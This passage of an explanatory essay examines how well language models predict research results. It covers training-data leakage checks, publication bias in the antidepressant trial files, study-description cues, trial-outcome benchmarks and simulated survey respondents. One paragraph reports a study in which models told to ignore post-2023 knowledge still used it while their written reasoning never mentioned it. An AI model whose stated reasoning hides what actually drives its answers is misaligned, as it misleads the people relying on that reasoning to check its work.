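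A more precise comparison did find a drop. It used archived ForecastBench forecasts that GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1 had made before the events, so they could not contain leaked answers. GPT-5.5's advantage over those forecasts fell by 0.078 at its stated cutoff of December 2025, which suggests that it remembered some outcomes from before that date. The drop also came at the date the developer gave, which is mildly reassuring for tests that use later results.

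### The defences and their gaps

| Defence | What it stops | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Using only results from after the cutoff | Most memorised papers | Earlier talks and preprints, or results the model saw because the stated cutoff was wrong |
| Limiting search by date | Pages that first appeared later | Old pages with new content |
| Asking what the model recalls | Results it can state openly | Memory that shifts a forecast without appearing in an answer |
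| Dropping the best-predicted studies | A few results known almost exactly | Faint memory spread over many studies |
| Freezing forecasts before the result is known | Memory of the result, and later web pages | Hints in the description and human forecasts |

A model's training data can end before or after its stated cutoff. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, searched the training data of OLMo-2, an open model, for documents from the US central bank's rate-setting committee. The latest were from November 2022, a year before the model's stated cutoff. A version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 may have seen later data. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that month, though it may have guessed. A model's release date is a safer limit,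 because its training must have ended by then.

Testers also have to choose the right date for each study. Fezzi grouped trials by when their results appeared in the registry, but the trials themselves had been public for much longer. The models could still identify 36% to 66% of the trials whose results were posted from 2025 on.

Many researchers compare a model's accuracy on studies published before and after its training cutoff. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher accuracy on papers from 2024 than on earlier ones, and treats this as evidence against memorisation. Park and colleagues found an average error of 14.7 points out of 100 before the cutoff and 14.8 after it. Neither result rules out memorisation, because the later papers may have been easier to predict, which could hide the benefit of memory on the earlier ones.

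Comparing two models with different cutoffs is more informative. Claude Opus 5.5's stated cutoff is June 2026, six months after GPT-5.5's. If Claude's lead in Fezzi's study came from remembered outcomes, it should have been largest on trials that only Claude could have seen. But Claude's AUC was only 0.01 higher on those trials, and 0.24 higher on trials that neither model could have seen. The second group had only 43 trials, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but the pattern is the opposite of what memorisation would produce.

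Testers can add a filter that reads each search result and removes those with later facts. *OracleProto* (2026) reports that 137 of 10,000 search results still leaked after such a filter. If leaks were spread evenly, a model that read 50 results would have about an even chance of seeing one. Filters also can't undo the search engine's ranking, which reflects what people later found important. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology.

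Park and colleagues replaced GPT-5's built-in web search with a tool that excluded the source papers, after finding that the built-in search made about 70% of them identifiable. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching copies of the web stored before the cutoff, which solves the problem of pages updated after it.

### Asking the model what it remembers

Lu and colleagues wanted to know whether GPT-4o's scores for finance papers predicted which ones leading journals would publish. The model's training data ended in October 2023, before any of the papers came out in a journal, but the data might have included an author's CV that mentioned a journal's interest. So they gave the model each paper's title and authors and asked for the paper's publication status.

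Asked whether each paper had been published, GPT-4o answered that it did not know for 90% of them and called the other 10% published. It made this claim for 10.4% of the papers that remained unpublished and only 7.4% of those that were published, so it was guessing. Lu and colleagues could tell only because they had also asked about unpublished papers, since the correct claims alone might have looked like memory. After they adjusted for these claims, the model's scores for the papers predicted publication almost as well as before.

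The check did find one suspicious case. The model named the right journal for a paper submitted before the cutoff and accepted afterwards, so Lu and colleagues excluded the paper.

Without a comparison of this kind, a good guess can look like memory in a recall check. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) describes a check in which a model is prompted for a study's published effect size without being given the data. The study is flagged if the answer is within 0.05 SD of the published value. A model that had never seen the result but forecast it accurately would also trigger the flag.

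Arunkumar and colleagues measured how well models can guess. They gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter had been above 2%. Some of the models had trained only on text from before most of the quarters in question, yet they reached an AUC of up to 0.64 because they had picked up associations between dates and growth. A recall check should therefore compare a model with others that cannot know the answer, rather than with chance.

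A model can also use knowledge that it does not report. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, told nine models to forecast past events using only what people knew before 2023. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the models' scores on events they could have seen in training and their scores on events they could not. Their written reasoning almost never mentioned later facts, but their forecasts still benefited from them. Models trained to reason had cleaner written reasoning but larger remaining gaps. Reasoning that mentions no later facts is therefore poor evidence that a forecast did not use them.

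### Dropping studies and freezing forecasts

Vivalt excluded the most accurately forecast papers, in increasing numbers, and checked how the results changed. If a model's success came from a few leaked papers, its advantage would disappear once they were excluded. The check is weaker against faint memory. With *w* = 0.2 on every study, no single forecast would look suspiciously exact, and dropping the best ones would leave the accuracy of the rest just as inflated. The check also removes forecasts that were accurate without leakage, so the remaining score understates the skill of a model that hadn't seen the answers.

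Recording forecasts before anyone knows the results avoids these problems but requires a long wait. Park and colleagues tried a faster approach, forecasting 79 results right after the papers came out and before search engines had indexed them. GPT-5's average error was 15.0 points, close to its error on the older papers. This is good evidence that its accuracy did not depend on having read the papers, although the results were already public and the study descriptions came from finished papers.

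Even a forecast recorded before the event can rely on human forecasts. ForecastBench collects its forecasts before the events happen, but its baseline models still got most of their score from the market price. Testers can prevent this by withholding human forecasts or by giving credit only for improving on them.

### What a clean check leaves in place

These defences all test for information about one particular result. Publication bias requires no such information, because it affects the new papers used to test a model in the same way as the old papers it learned from. A model that learned to predict 0.19 SD from published studies of the reading programme would match the average in next year's papers and pass every leakage check, even though the true effect is 0.10 SD.

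Knowing that a study has a published answer can be a clue to what the answer is. Paleka and colleagues imagine a visitor from 2035 who asks us to predict whether we will find alien life before 2040, and who can already grade our prediction. The answer must be yes, because a no could not be confirmed until 2040. Similarly, a model that knows it will be scored against a published paper can infer that the result was worth publishing and raise its forecast.

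A model can also learn its field's conventions without seeing any of the answers, so a check that finds no leaked answers does not rule this out. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their models may rely on reporting conventions. The small GPT-2 that matched the experts on BrainBench could have learned its field's conventions too.

In the finance study, papers that GPT-4o scored one standard deviation higher were 44% more likely to appear in a top-three finance journal. The recall check makes memory an unlikely explanation. But the scores predicted editors' decisions, and Lu and colleagues did not test whether the findings in the higher-scoring papers were more often true.

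## How do selective publication and field habits shape what a model expects?

Selective publication makes effects look larger than they are. Suppose the reading programme's true effect were 0.20 SD, rather than the 0.10 SD of the earlier example. If researchers ran the 400-pupil experiment many times, with a standard error of 0.10 SD, their estimates would average 0.20 SD. But if journals published only the significant positive estimates, those above 0.196 SD, about half of all the estimates would be published, and those would average 0.28 SD. A model that learned this published average exactly would overestimate the programme's effect by 0.08 SD.

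### Why published effects are too large

If the estimates follow a bell curve around the true effect *θ*, with standard error *s*, and journals publish only those above a cutoff *c*, the published average is

*θ* + *s* · φ(*a*) / (1 − Φ(*a*)), where *a* = (*c* − *θ*)/*s*.

Here φ(*a*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *a*, and 1 − Φ(*a*) is the share of estimates above the cutoff. In the example, *a* = −0.04, so the published average is 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.399/0.516 ≈ 0.28 SD.

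The exaggeration depends on the size of the study, because a small study needs a luckier estimate to reach significance. The true effect is 0.20 SD in every row of this table:

| Pupils | Standard error | Share of estimates published | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 SD | 17% | 0.50 SD |
| 400 | 0.10 SD | 52% | 0.28 SD |
| 1,600 | 0.05 SD | 98% | 0.20 SD |

Reading more papers does not correct for selective publication, because averaging a thousand selected estimates from 400-pupil studies only makes the 0.28 SD figure more precise.

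The exaggerated forecast even scores better than an accurate one when published papers are the answer key. Against the published 400-pupil studies, a forecast of 0.28 SD has an average squared error of 0.004, compared with 0.010 for a forecast of the exact true effect. Against unselected repeats of the same experiment, the exaggerated forecast scores worse, with an error of 0.016 compared with 0.010. Someone who chose between models making these two forecasts by their scores on published papers would choose the wrong one for the school district.

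### How strong the filter is

Real journals do publish some null results, so the filter is weaker than in this example. Its strength is hard to measure because the missing studies are not in the literature. Antidepressants are an unusually good case for measuring it, because drug companies have to register with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial they intend to use in support of an application, specify the analysis in advance and hand over the data afterwards. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 drugs with the journal articles about them.

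| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Someone who read only the journals would conclude that 94% of the trials had succeeded (48 of 51). In the FDA's files, 51% had.

The average effect was 0.31 SD across all the trials in the FDA's files. For the published trials, it was 0.37 SD using the FDA's figures and 0.41 SD using the figures in the articles. So leaving out unpublished trials added about 0.06 SD, and the way authors reported the remaining trials added another 0.04 SD. In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the planned main outcome had not reached significance. Nine omitted it, and the other two gave more prominence to a better result.

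A model trained only on those articles would predict an effect of about 0.41 SD in the next antidepressant trial. But the FDA's reviews are public, and Turner and colleagues published their comparison in a leading medical journal, so a real model's training data probably include the correction too.

The effect of selective publication also changes over time. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. This time, journals reported 7 of the 15 unsuccessful trials accurately, and the average effect was 0.29 SD in the articles and 0.24 SD in the FDA's files. When the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap disappeared. A forecaster who had learned to subtract 0.10 SD from published antidepressant effects would have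 predicted 0.19 SD for the newer drugs, 0.05 SD below the average in the FDA's files.

Reporting bias extends beyond antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* collected cases involving around 50 treatments for 40 conditions, but a collection of known cases cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is.

Psychology has no regulator with a complete set of files, but Registered Reports offer a comparison. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 152 standard articles and 71 Registered Reports. It found positive results in 96% of the standard articles and 44% of the Registered Reports, the rates that Briggs and colleagues cite. A forecaster who gave every study a 96% chance of a positive result would have an excellent Brier score of 0.04 on the standard articles, but 0.52 on the Registered Reports, about twice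 as bad as always answering 50%.

Scheel and colleagues suggest that Registered Reports reduce publication bias, false positives or both. The 52-point gap may overstate the format's effect, because researchers may choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they already doubt. The antidepressant comparison avoids this problem because it follows the same trials from the regulator's files to the journals.

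### What a study description gives away

A model can also predict a result from what the researchers seem to expect. Researchers usually state a direction, for example by testing whether a programme *improves* reading rather than whether it affects reading. Most papers support their authors' hypothesis, so a model can often predict the published result by repeating the stated direction.

The sample size reveals roughly how large an effect the researchers expected. A common rule for giving a study 80% power is

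*n* ≈ 16/*δ*²,

where *n* is the number of people in each group and *δ* is the expected effect in SD. Reversing the rule gives *δ* ≈ 4/√*n*. Researchers who recruit 64 people per group probably hope for an effect of about 0.5 SD, and those who recruit 400 per group for about 0.2 SD.

The methods can contain other hints. A one-sided statistical test reveals the expected direction, and a plan to study *why* a programme works suggests that the researchers expect it to work. The choice of comparison can also hint at the result. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 papers that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids. In 93% of the papers, the authors claimed to beat traditional methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. A model could correctly predict another such claim without knowing whether the new method is any good.

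These hints can contain real information about the world. Researchers may have pilot data, a sound theory or years of experience with similar programmes, and a forecaster who ignored their expectations would often do worse. But those expectations may also come from the inflated literature. Suppose researchers read that reading programmes like theirs raise scores by 0.28 SD. For 80% power, they need about 200 pupils per group, which gives a standard error of 0.10 SD. If the true effect is 0.20 SD, their power is only 52%, and the estimates that reach significance will again average 0.28 SD. The old papers, the sample size and the next published paper would then all reflect the same inflated estimate.

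Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, measured how much models can predict from the rest of a trial's description without knowing the treatment. The test used 878 comparisons between a treatment group and a control group, from 655 registered trials that posted results in 2023 or later. Models forecast the difference between the groups in the share of patients with a given outcome, once from the full description and once with the treatment's name and details removed. Koyun scored the forecasts by how much they reduced squared error, as a fraction of the error from always predicting the average difference in earlier trials.

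Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.57 with the drug shown and 0.46 with it hidden, so about four-fifths of its apparent skill did not depend on being told the treatment. A simpler program that Koyun trained on the results of earlier trials scored higher with the drug hidden (0.30) than with it shown (0.21).

Much of this is legitimate knowledge. A drug usually looks better against a placebo than against another effective drug, and some outcomes leave more room for improvement than others. But a researcher can't use any of it to determine whether a particular drug works, even though it accounts for most of the model's score.

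Even with the drug's name hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the class of drug correctly from the remaining text 45% of the time, compared with 2% by chance, and the exact drug 21% of the time. For example, a trial that admits only patients who have never taken a certain type of medicine is probably testing that type. Some of the 0.46 may therefore reflect knowledge of pharmacology. Some may also reflect memory, because all the trials were old enough for Claude Sonnet 5 to have seen their results in training. The simpler program could not have seen the test results, so its 0.30 is better evidence that a trial's design predicts its result.

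Claude Sonnet 5 used the drug's identity when it was available. When Koyun swapped the descriptions of the treatment and control groups, the model's forecast changed direction in 86% of the comparisons where it had predicted a noticeable difference. Replacing the real drug with an unrelated one made the forecasts worse than hiding the real drug's identity did.

### Do models expect too many trials to succeed?

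If models have absorbed publication bias, they should overestimate how often trials succeed. Completed tests on registered trials do not show this consistently.

*Can artificial intelligence predict clinical trial outcomes?* (2024) found that all the language models it tested, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, had difficulty recognising trials with negative outcomes. HINT, a program built specifically to predict trial outcomes, was better at this. This fits the publication-bias explanation, but the language models are now old.

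By contrast, the four newer models in Fezzi's study of cancer trials underestimated how often trials finish. The average probability of completion they forecast ranged from 66% to 71%, while 75% of the trials finished. Also, between 30% and 53% of the trials that each model recalled as having stopped early had in fact finished. These results are evidence against a general optimism about trials. They are weaker evidence against optimism about drugs, because a trial can finish and show that the drug does nothing. Lack of efficacy or futility was the stated reason for only 16% of the stopped trials in Fezzi's data.

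In *CT Open*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked directly about trial results, such as whether a treatment would do significantly better than its comparator on a given outcome. They wrote the questions from the trials' registered plans and searched the web to exclude any trial whose results had appeared before a cutoff date. They scored the answers by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each possible correct answer, so always predicting success on yes-or-no questions scores 50%.

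On superiority questions from the summer 2025 set, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 74%, and logistic regression scored 73%. On whether a trial would meet its endpoint (its planned measure of success), the two models both scored 58%, and a small neural network scored 68%. The simple programs had trained on thousands of older trials. Wang and colleagues found that two of these programs relied most on the wording of the endpoint, comparator and entry criteria. Of the other features, the trial's locations and type of sponsor mattered most. A sponsor does not change how a drug works, but it may affect which drugs reach a trial and how well the trial runs.

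Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80% on endpoint questions in the winter 2025 set, some of which it could have seen in training. Wang and colleagues cite its weaker results on the later set as a reason to use fresh questions. But the score of GPT-5, which they did not mark as possibly contaminated, fell almost as far, from 78% to 58%, so the later endpoint questions may simply have been harder.

Balanced accuracy does not show whether a model's mistakes were mostly optimistic. Neither does squared error, which Koyun used, because it treats overestimates and underestimates alike. Koyun did find that Claude Sonnet 5 was overconfident in another way, since the ranges it gave as 90% certain contained the result only 70% of the time. It is not yet known whether current models expect too many drugs to work.

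### Two arguments about missing failures

Two papers from 2026 argue that the shortage of published failures will make AI a worse guide to research, but neither measures this effect in a model.

*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* includes no empirical validation. Besides its proposed test of trial forecasts, it suggests giving models records of related successes, related failures, both or neither, and checking which helps most. It also suggests comparing medical fields, and predicts that models will make larger errors in fields with more publication bias. The best evidence it cites comes from chemistry, where adding failed reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions.

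The proposed test of trial forecasts should compare the average forecast across *all* the trials with the share that succeeded. The paper predicts that models will give high chances of success to trials that failed, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster will do this too. Suppose half of all trials succeed and their descriptions don't help predict which ones. The best forecast is then 50% for each trial, which looks too optimistic for every failure and too pessimistic for every success.

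Chauhan's *Dead Science Walking* is about AI systems that search the literature, propose hypotheses and judge their own proposals. Besides the figure for psychology, Chauhan gives rough null result gaps of 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology, based on older replication studies. Chauhan argues that an AI system will widen the gap by a factor of 1.4 when it retrieves papers, 1.3 when it summarises them and 1.2 when it evaluates ideas, for a combined factor of 2.18.

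The three factors are assumptions. Chauhan chose the last one partly because AI judges tend to prefer whichever answer they see first, a tendency that has no obvious connection to positive results. Lower values give a total of 1.33 or 1.52, but every version assumes factors above 1, so the calculation cannot show that amplification happens.

Chauhan's main example, ego depletion, is more persuasive. It is the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. Early studies supported it, but a large preregistered replication in 2016 found little effect. A system that retrieved only the early papers could propose a new intervention based on ego depletion without making up any facts.

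A model trained on later text may have learned about the failed replication, but it may not use that knowledge. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 retracted or otherwise suspect papers and never mentioned the problems. Chauhan proposes databases of null results, scores that penalise reliance on retracted papers, and a public statement of what each system's sources include. The databases would help most with forecasting, because a model cannot learn from unrecorded results.

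### Tests that would separate the two targets

| Test | If the model predicts true effects | If the model predicts the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Original studies and large replications of them | Forecasts are closer to the replications | Forecasts are closer to the originals |
| Every study in a programme, published or not | The average forecast matches the average of all results | The average forecast is too high |
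| Registered Reports | Forecasts are about right on average | The model expects too many positive results |
| All trials in a registry, listed before they start | The forecast success rate matches the real one | The forecast success rate is too high |

Replications provide the most direct comparison of effect sizes. In the reading example, a model that had learned the literature would forecast 0.28 SD, and replications would average 0.20 SD. If each replication had a standard error of 0.10 SD, about 13 would usually be enough to detect the difference, though a real test would need more because true effects vary between studies. Testers should use replications that are reported regardless of their results, and should check whether the replicators studied similar people, since the effect may really be smaller in a new population.

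Testing a model on unpublished studies alone would be misleading. In the same example, the unpublished estimates average 0.12 SD, because the estimates that were high by chance got published. A forecaster who knew the true effect would overestimate the unpublished results by 0.08 SD and underestimate the published ones by the same amount. An error on one group is therefore not proof of publication bias, and testers need to combine the two. The FDA's antidepressant files cover both groups and would give a target of 0.31 SD rather than 0.41, but the results have been public for years, so models may have learned them. Archives of survey experiments also include unpublished studies, and models have tended to overestimate the effects in them.

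Another advantage of Registered Reports is that testers can take the study description from the accepted plan, which was written before the results were known. Testers can also give a model the same plan twice, labeled once as a Registered Report and once as a standard article. A model that accounts for publication bias should predict a positive result less often for the Registered Report, but its estimate of the true effect should hardly change.

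Registries list trials before their outcomes are known, but many sponsors never post their results. Suppose a registry lists 100 trials, 70 report results and 40 of those succeed. The success rate among reported trials is 57%, but the rate among all 100 could be from 40% to 70%. A model whose forecasts averaged 57% would look calibrated on the reported trials but could still be far too optimistic across all 100. If its forecasts averaged 75%, it would be too optimistic even if every missing trial had succeeded.

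## Can models predict survey experiments, including unpublished ones?

A survey experiment randomly assigns people to read different texts and then asks them all the same questions. Because the assignment is random, the difference between the groups' average answers estimates the effect of the text. In a paper in *Nature*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer (2026) tested whether GPT-4, a model from 2023, could predict the results of 70 such experiments, all of which were preregistered and used nationally representative samples of Americans. The experiments had 119,330 participants and produced 469 effects.

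GPT-4's forecasts correlated strongly with the measured effects, even for studies that nobody had published or posted online by the model's training cutoff. But the forecasts were too large, around twice the size of the real effects according to a commentary on the paper by Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology.

### Simulated respondents

Ashokkumar and colleagues did not ask GPT-4 how large an effect would be. They gave it a description of an imaginary person, the message from one condition of an experiment and a survey question, and asked how that person would answer. Such an imaginary person is called a simulated respondent. The researchers repeated this with descriptions that together resembled the US population, averaged the answers in each condition, and compared the averages. For a treatment and a control group, the forecast effect is

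*F* = (average simulated answer with the treatment) − (average simulated answer without it).

Suppose the question measures agreement on a scale from 1 to 5. If the simulated answers average 3.6 among people who read a message about vaccines and 3.2 among people who did not, the forecast effect is 0.4 points.

The subtraction removes any error that is the same in both conditions. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 40% to 44% among real respondents and from 60% to 68% among simulated ones. The simulation overestimates support by at least 20 points in each condition, but it gets the direction of the effect right and overestimates its size by only 4 points.

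A model can forecast experiments fairly well and still be a poor substitute for an opinion poll. In a Pew Research Center report, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith (2026) tested digital twins, which are simulated respondents modelled on particular real people. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Bickley notes that forecasts in the *Nature* study, by contrast, were somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. The findings about Republicans can both be right, because a model could misjudge how many Republicans hold a view and still predict how much a message would change their views.

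### A better answer key than journal abstracts

BrainBench took its answers from published abstracts, which report what authors chose to emphasise. The survey archive's results reflect the world more closely, because preregistration limited researchers' freedom to pick a flattering analysis, the archive included experiments that no journal had selected, and the samples were large, at about 1,700 people per experiment. The model also made its forecasts from the messages and questions themselves, so it had less chance to pick up the hints that authors leave when they describe a study whose result they know.

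The estimates still contain noise. If an experiment divided 1,700 people equally between seven treatments and a control group, each group would have about 213 people, and the standard error of each effect would be about 0.10 SD. But if nobody selected the estimates for their size, a forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating the effects.

A high correlation on studies that were not yet public is strong evidence against memorisation. It is weaker evidence about publication bias, because journals may still have selected those studies for their striking results. Testing for that bias would require a separate score for experiments that researchers never wrote up, like those Franco and colleagues tracked down.

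The archive also covers a narrow part of social science, which Bickley describes as text-based survey experiments from the US. People who say in a survey that they intend to get vaccinated may never make an appointment, and a message that persuades Americans may not work in Nigeria or Japan. According to Stanford University's account of the project (2025), typical experiments on attitudes also use short videos and games, and a written description of a video leaves out much of what viewers respond to.

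### How strong was the correlation?

The study's 2024 preprint, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, used a slightly different dataset of 476 effects and 105,165 participants. It reported a correlation of 0.85 overall and 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data. Memorisation should have made the correlation lower for unpublished studies, although these may simply have been easier to predict. The *Nature* paper again found strong correlations for both published and unpublished studies. It also found high correlations for well-known open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), so the result does not depend on a single company's system.

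Noise in the experiments lowers the correlation, and adjusting for it raises the preprint's figure from 0.85 to 0.91. This implies that about 13% of the variation in the measured effects was noise, since (0.85/0.91)² ≈ 0.87.

*Position* (2025), which argues for simulated respondents as a research method, overstates the adjusted result by describing GPT-4 as predicting "91% of the variation" in average effects. The share of variation is the square of the correlation, so the correct figure is 83%, and even that applies only after the forecasts have been rescaled to fit the results.

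A high correlation across many experiments also does not guarantee that a model can choose the best treatment within one of them. Some kinds of experiment have larger effects than others. If these differences between experiments accounted for 70% of the variation in effects, a forecaster who knew only each experiment's average effect would reach a correlation of √0.7 ≈ 0.84.

Megastudies, which test many treatments for the same problem at once, are a harder test. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 15 of them with 606 effects, up from nine megastudies in the preprint, and GPT-4's predictions correlated less strongly with the results than in the main archive. The treatments in a megastudy are often all plausible attempts to change the same behaviour, so their effects may differ by less than the noise in the estimates. Experts also found these studies hard, and their pooled forecasts, which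 average several experts' predictions for each effect, had correlations comparable to GPT-4's.

In the main archive, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. The preprint made the stronger claim that it was "equaling or surpassing" human forecasters. Pooled forecasts are hard to match because individual errors partly cancel in the average, so the pool is usually more accurate than a typical individual.

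Bickley points out that combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone. That can happen only if their errors differ. If two forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *c*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the expected squared error by (1 + *c*)/2, so the error falls by a quarter when *c* = 0.5 and not at all when *c* = 1. As on BrainBench, the people seem to have known something that the model missed.

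### The right order and the wrong size

Imagine three messages with true effects of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 SD, and forecasts of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 SD. The correlation is exactly 1. The errors are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 SD, which are the same errors that someone would make by predicting zero every time. In general, if every forecast is exactly twice the true effect *θ*, its squared error is

(2*θ* − *θ*)² = *θ*² = (0 − *θ*)².

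So the forecasts put the messages in perfect order but have the same squared error as always predicting zero.

This holds for imperfect forecasts as well. Let *R* be the measured effect and *F* the forecast, and suppose that multiplying the forecasts by *b* gives the smallest average squared error. Then E[*RF*] = *b* · E[*F*²], and the error of the uncorrected forecasts is

E[(*R* − *F*)²] = E[*R*²] + (1 − 2*b*) · E[*F*²].

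If the best correction is to halve the forecasts (*b* = 0.5), the last term disappears and the error is E[*R*²], the same as from always predicting zero, no matter how high the correlation is. The table gives squared errors as a share of that baseline, for forecasts and effects that both average about zero.

| Correlation with results | Error of the original forecasts | Error after halving them |
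|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

With a correlation of 0.85, halving the forecasts would remove almost three-quarters of the error. The forecasts are informative, but a researcher needs results from real experiments to find out how much to shrink them.

A correction that works for one set of studies may fail for another. Suppose a team finds that forecasts should be halved in an archive where their correlation with the actual effects is 0.85, then halves forecasts for new studies where the correlation is only 0.425 and the spread of forecasts and effects is the same. The right multiplier is now 0.25, so the halved forecasts are again twice as large as they should be and no more accurate than forecasting zero every time. GPT-4's correlations were lower on the megastudies, so a correction from the main archive could easily be too weak for them.

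Overestimates matter most when researchers choose a sample size. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, detecting an effect of 0.20 SD with 80% power takes about 400 people per group, and detecting 0.10 SD takes about 1,600. A team that relied on a forecast of twice the true effect would therefore recruit a quarter of the people it needed.

### Why the effects come out too large

Publication bias is one possible cause of the inflated forecasts, since it can more than double the published effects of small studies. But GPT-4 predicted individual answers, not the effect sizes that papers report. Publication bias would affect its forecasts only if the model had learned from papers, and from news stories about them, that people are easier to persuade than they are. Testers could check this by also asking the model to predict the effect size directly. If published effect sizes were the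 main cause, these direct forecasts should be at least as inflated as those calculated from simulated answers.

Another possible cause is that simulated respondents are too alike. In *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (2024), Park, Schoenegger and Zhu gave GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, questions from a large psychology replication project. It answered some of them almost the same way every time. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) found a similar problem in more recent simulations, which made some opinions look nearly universal and exaggerated the differences between demographic groups.

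When simulated answers vary too little, effects measured in standard deviations (SD) are inflated, because the change in the average answer is divided by the SD. If a message raises the average answer by 0.2 points and real answers have an SD of 2 points, the effect is 0.10 SD. If the simulated answers have an SD of 1 point, the same change is 0.20 SD.

Too little variation in a simulated population can also inflate effects measured in percentage points. Suppose people's attitudes to a policy follow a bell curve centred on the line between opposition and support, and a message moves everyone towards support by a tenth of a standard deviation. Support rises from 50% to 54%. If the simulated attitudes have half the spread, a shift of the same size raises support to 58%, because about twice as many people cross the line.

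Simulated respondents may also be too attentive. Some real participants skim, forget what they have just read or made up their minds years ago. If a message moves half the participants by 0.4 points and the rest not at all, the average effect is 0.2 points, but a model would forecast 0.4 if every simulated respondent absorbed the message. Inattention fits a twofold overestimate particularly well, but so does the bunching of attitudes, so we can't tell which is the cause from the size of the overestimate alone. An experiment could help separate them by comparing the forecasts with results from participants who passed checks that they had read the text. If inattention is the cause, the overestimate should be smaller for those participants.

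A model that exaggerates effects because it has learned inflated ones is predicting the literature. If it exaggerates because its simulated respondents are too uniform, it is predicting the world with a bad simulation, which better respondents could fix.

### Earlier tests with GPT-4

The *Nature* study followed several smaller or cruder tests. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked models to forecast the findings of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, compared with 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts and only 0.07 for GPT-3.5, an earlier version of the model. However, all the effects came from a single experiment, so a model with good knowledge of that one topic could do well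 on all of them.

*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* tested forecasts of 276 field experiments from the economics literature, which measure how people behave in real settings rather than how they answer surveys. Its automated system predicted the correct outcome about 78% of the time. *Simulating Public Opinion* reviews this work, giving the number of experiments as 319, and reports that accuracy was highly uneven and lower for studies of gender and of non-Western countries. Accuracy on these published outcomes also does not show whether the predicted effects were too large.

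*Can AI replace human subjects?* used GPT-4 as a simulated participant in 154 psychology experiments from leading journals. According to *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the 618 main effects but only 47% of the 138 interactions, and it distorted effect sizes. A main effect is the average difference a treatment makes. An interaction means that this difference depends on something else, for example if a message persuades young people but not old ones. A model can often get a main effect right by identifying which way a message pushes people, but getting an interaction right also requires predicting who responds more.

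Some of the interactions that the simulations did not reproduce may not be real. Interactions are harder to detect than main effects, so a published interaction is more likely to be a chance result from a small sample. The simulations were scored against the journals' original findings, so a simulation that correctly found no interaction would have counted as a failure.

### Training on past experiments

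GPT-4 learned about people mostly from general text. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on participants' answers. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 people in 210 experiments. On studies entirely excluded from training, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers 36% better.

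Training models on individual responses could help with all three suspected causes of exaggeration. These responses show how much people disagree, and they include the many participants whom a treatment did not affect. They also let a model learn from a study's data and not just its authors' conclusions.

But a model can closely match the distribution of answers and still fail to predict an effect. Suppose 50% of a control group and 54% of a treatment group support a policy. A model that predicts 52% for both is off by only 2 points in each group, but it predicts no treatment effect. Most effects are small compared with the differences between people, so a model can become much better at predicting answers without becoming much better at predicting effects.

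*Position* describes two related projects. In one, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, on data from 160 experiments, and it predicted behaviour better than existing cognitive models. In the other, researchers interviewed 1,052 people and gave each transcript to a model. The resulting simulations predicted participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did. This comparison accounts for people sometimes changing their answers.

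However, detailed information about a person does not reliably produce a good copy of them. *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors* built each twin from a person's answers to more than 500 questions on topics including personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences. The study tested the twins on published and unpublished research, with subjects ranging from politics to luxury shopping, and identified five systematic distortions. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, Science News, 2026) also reports that twins do not yet reproduce the views of the people they are based on. These failures concern individuals, and a model can be wrong about most individuals and still get an average effect right if its errors cancel.

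### Beyond the United States

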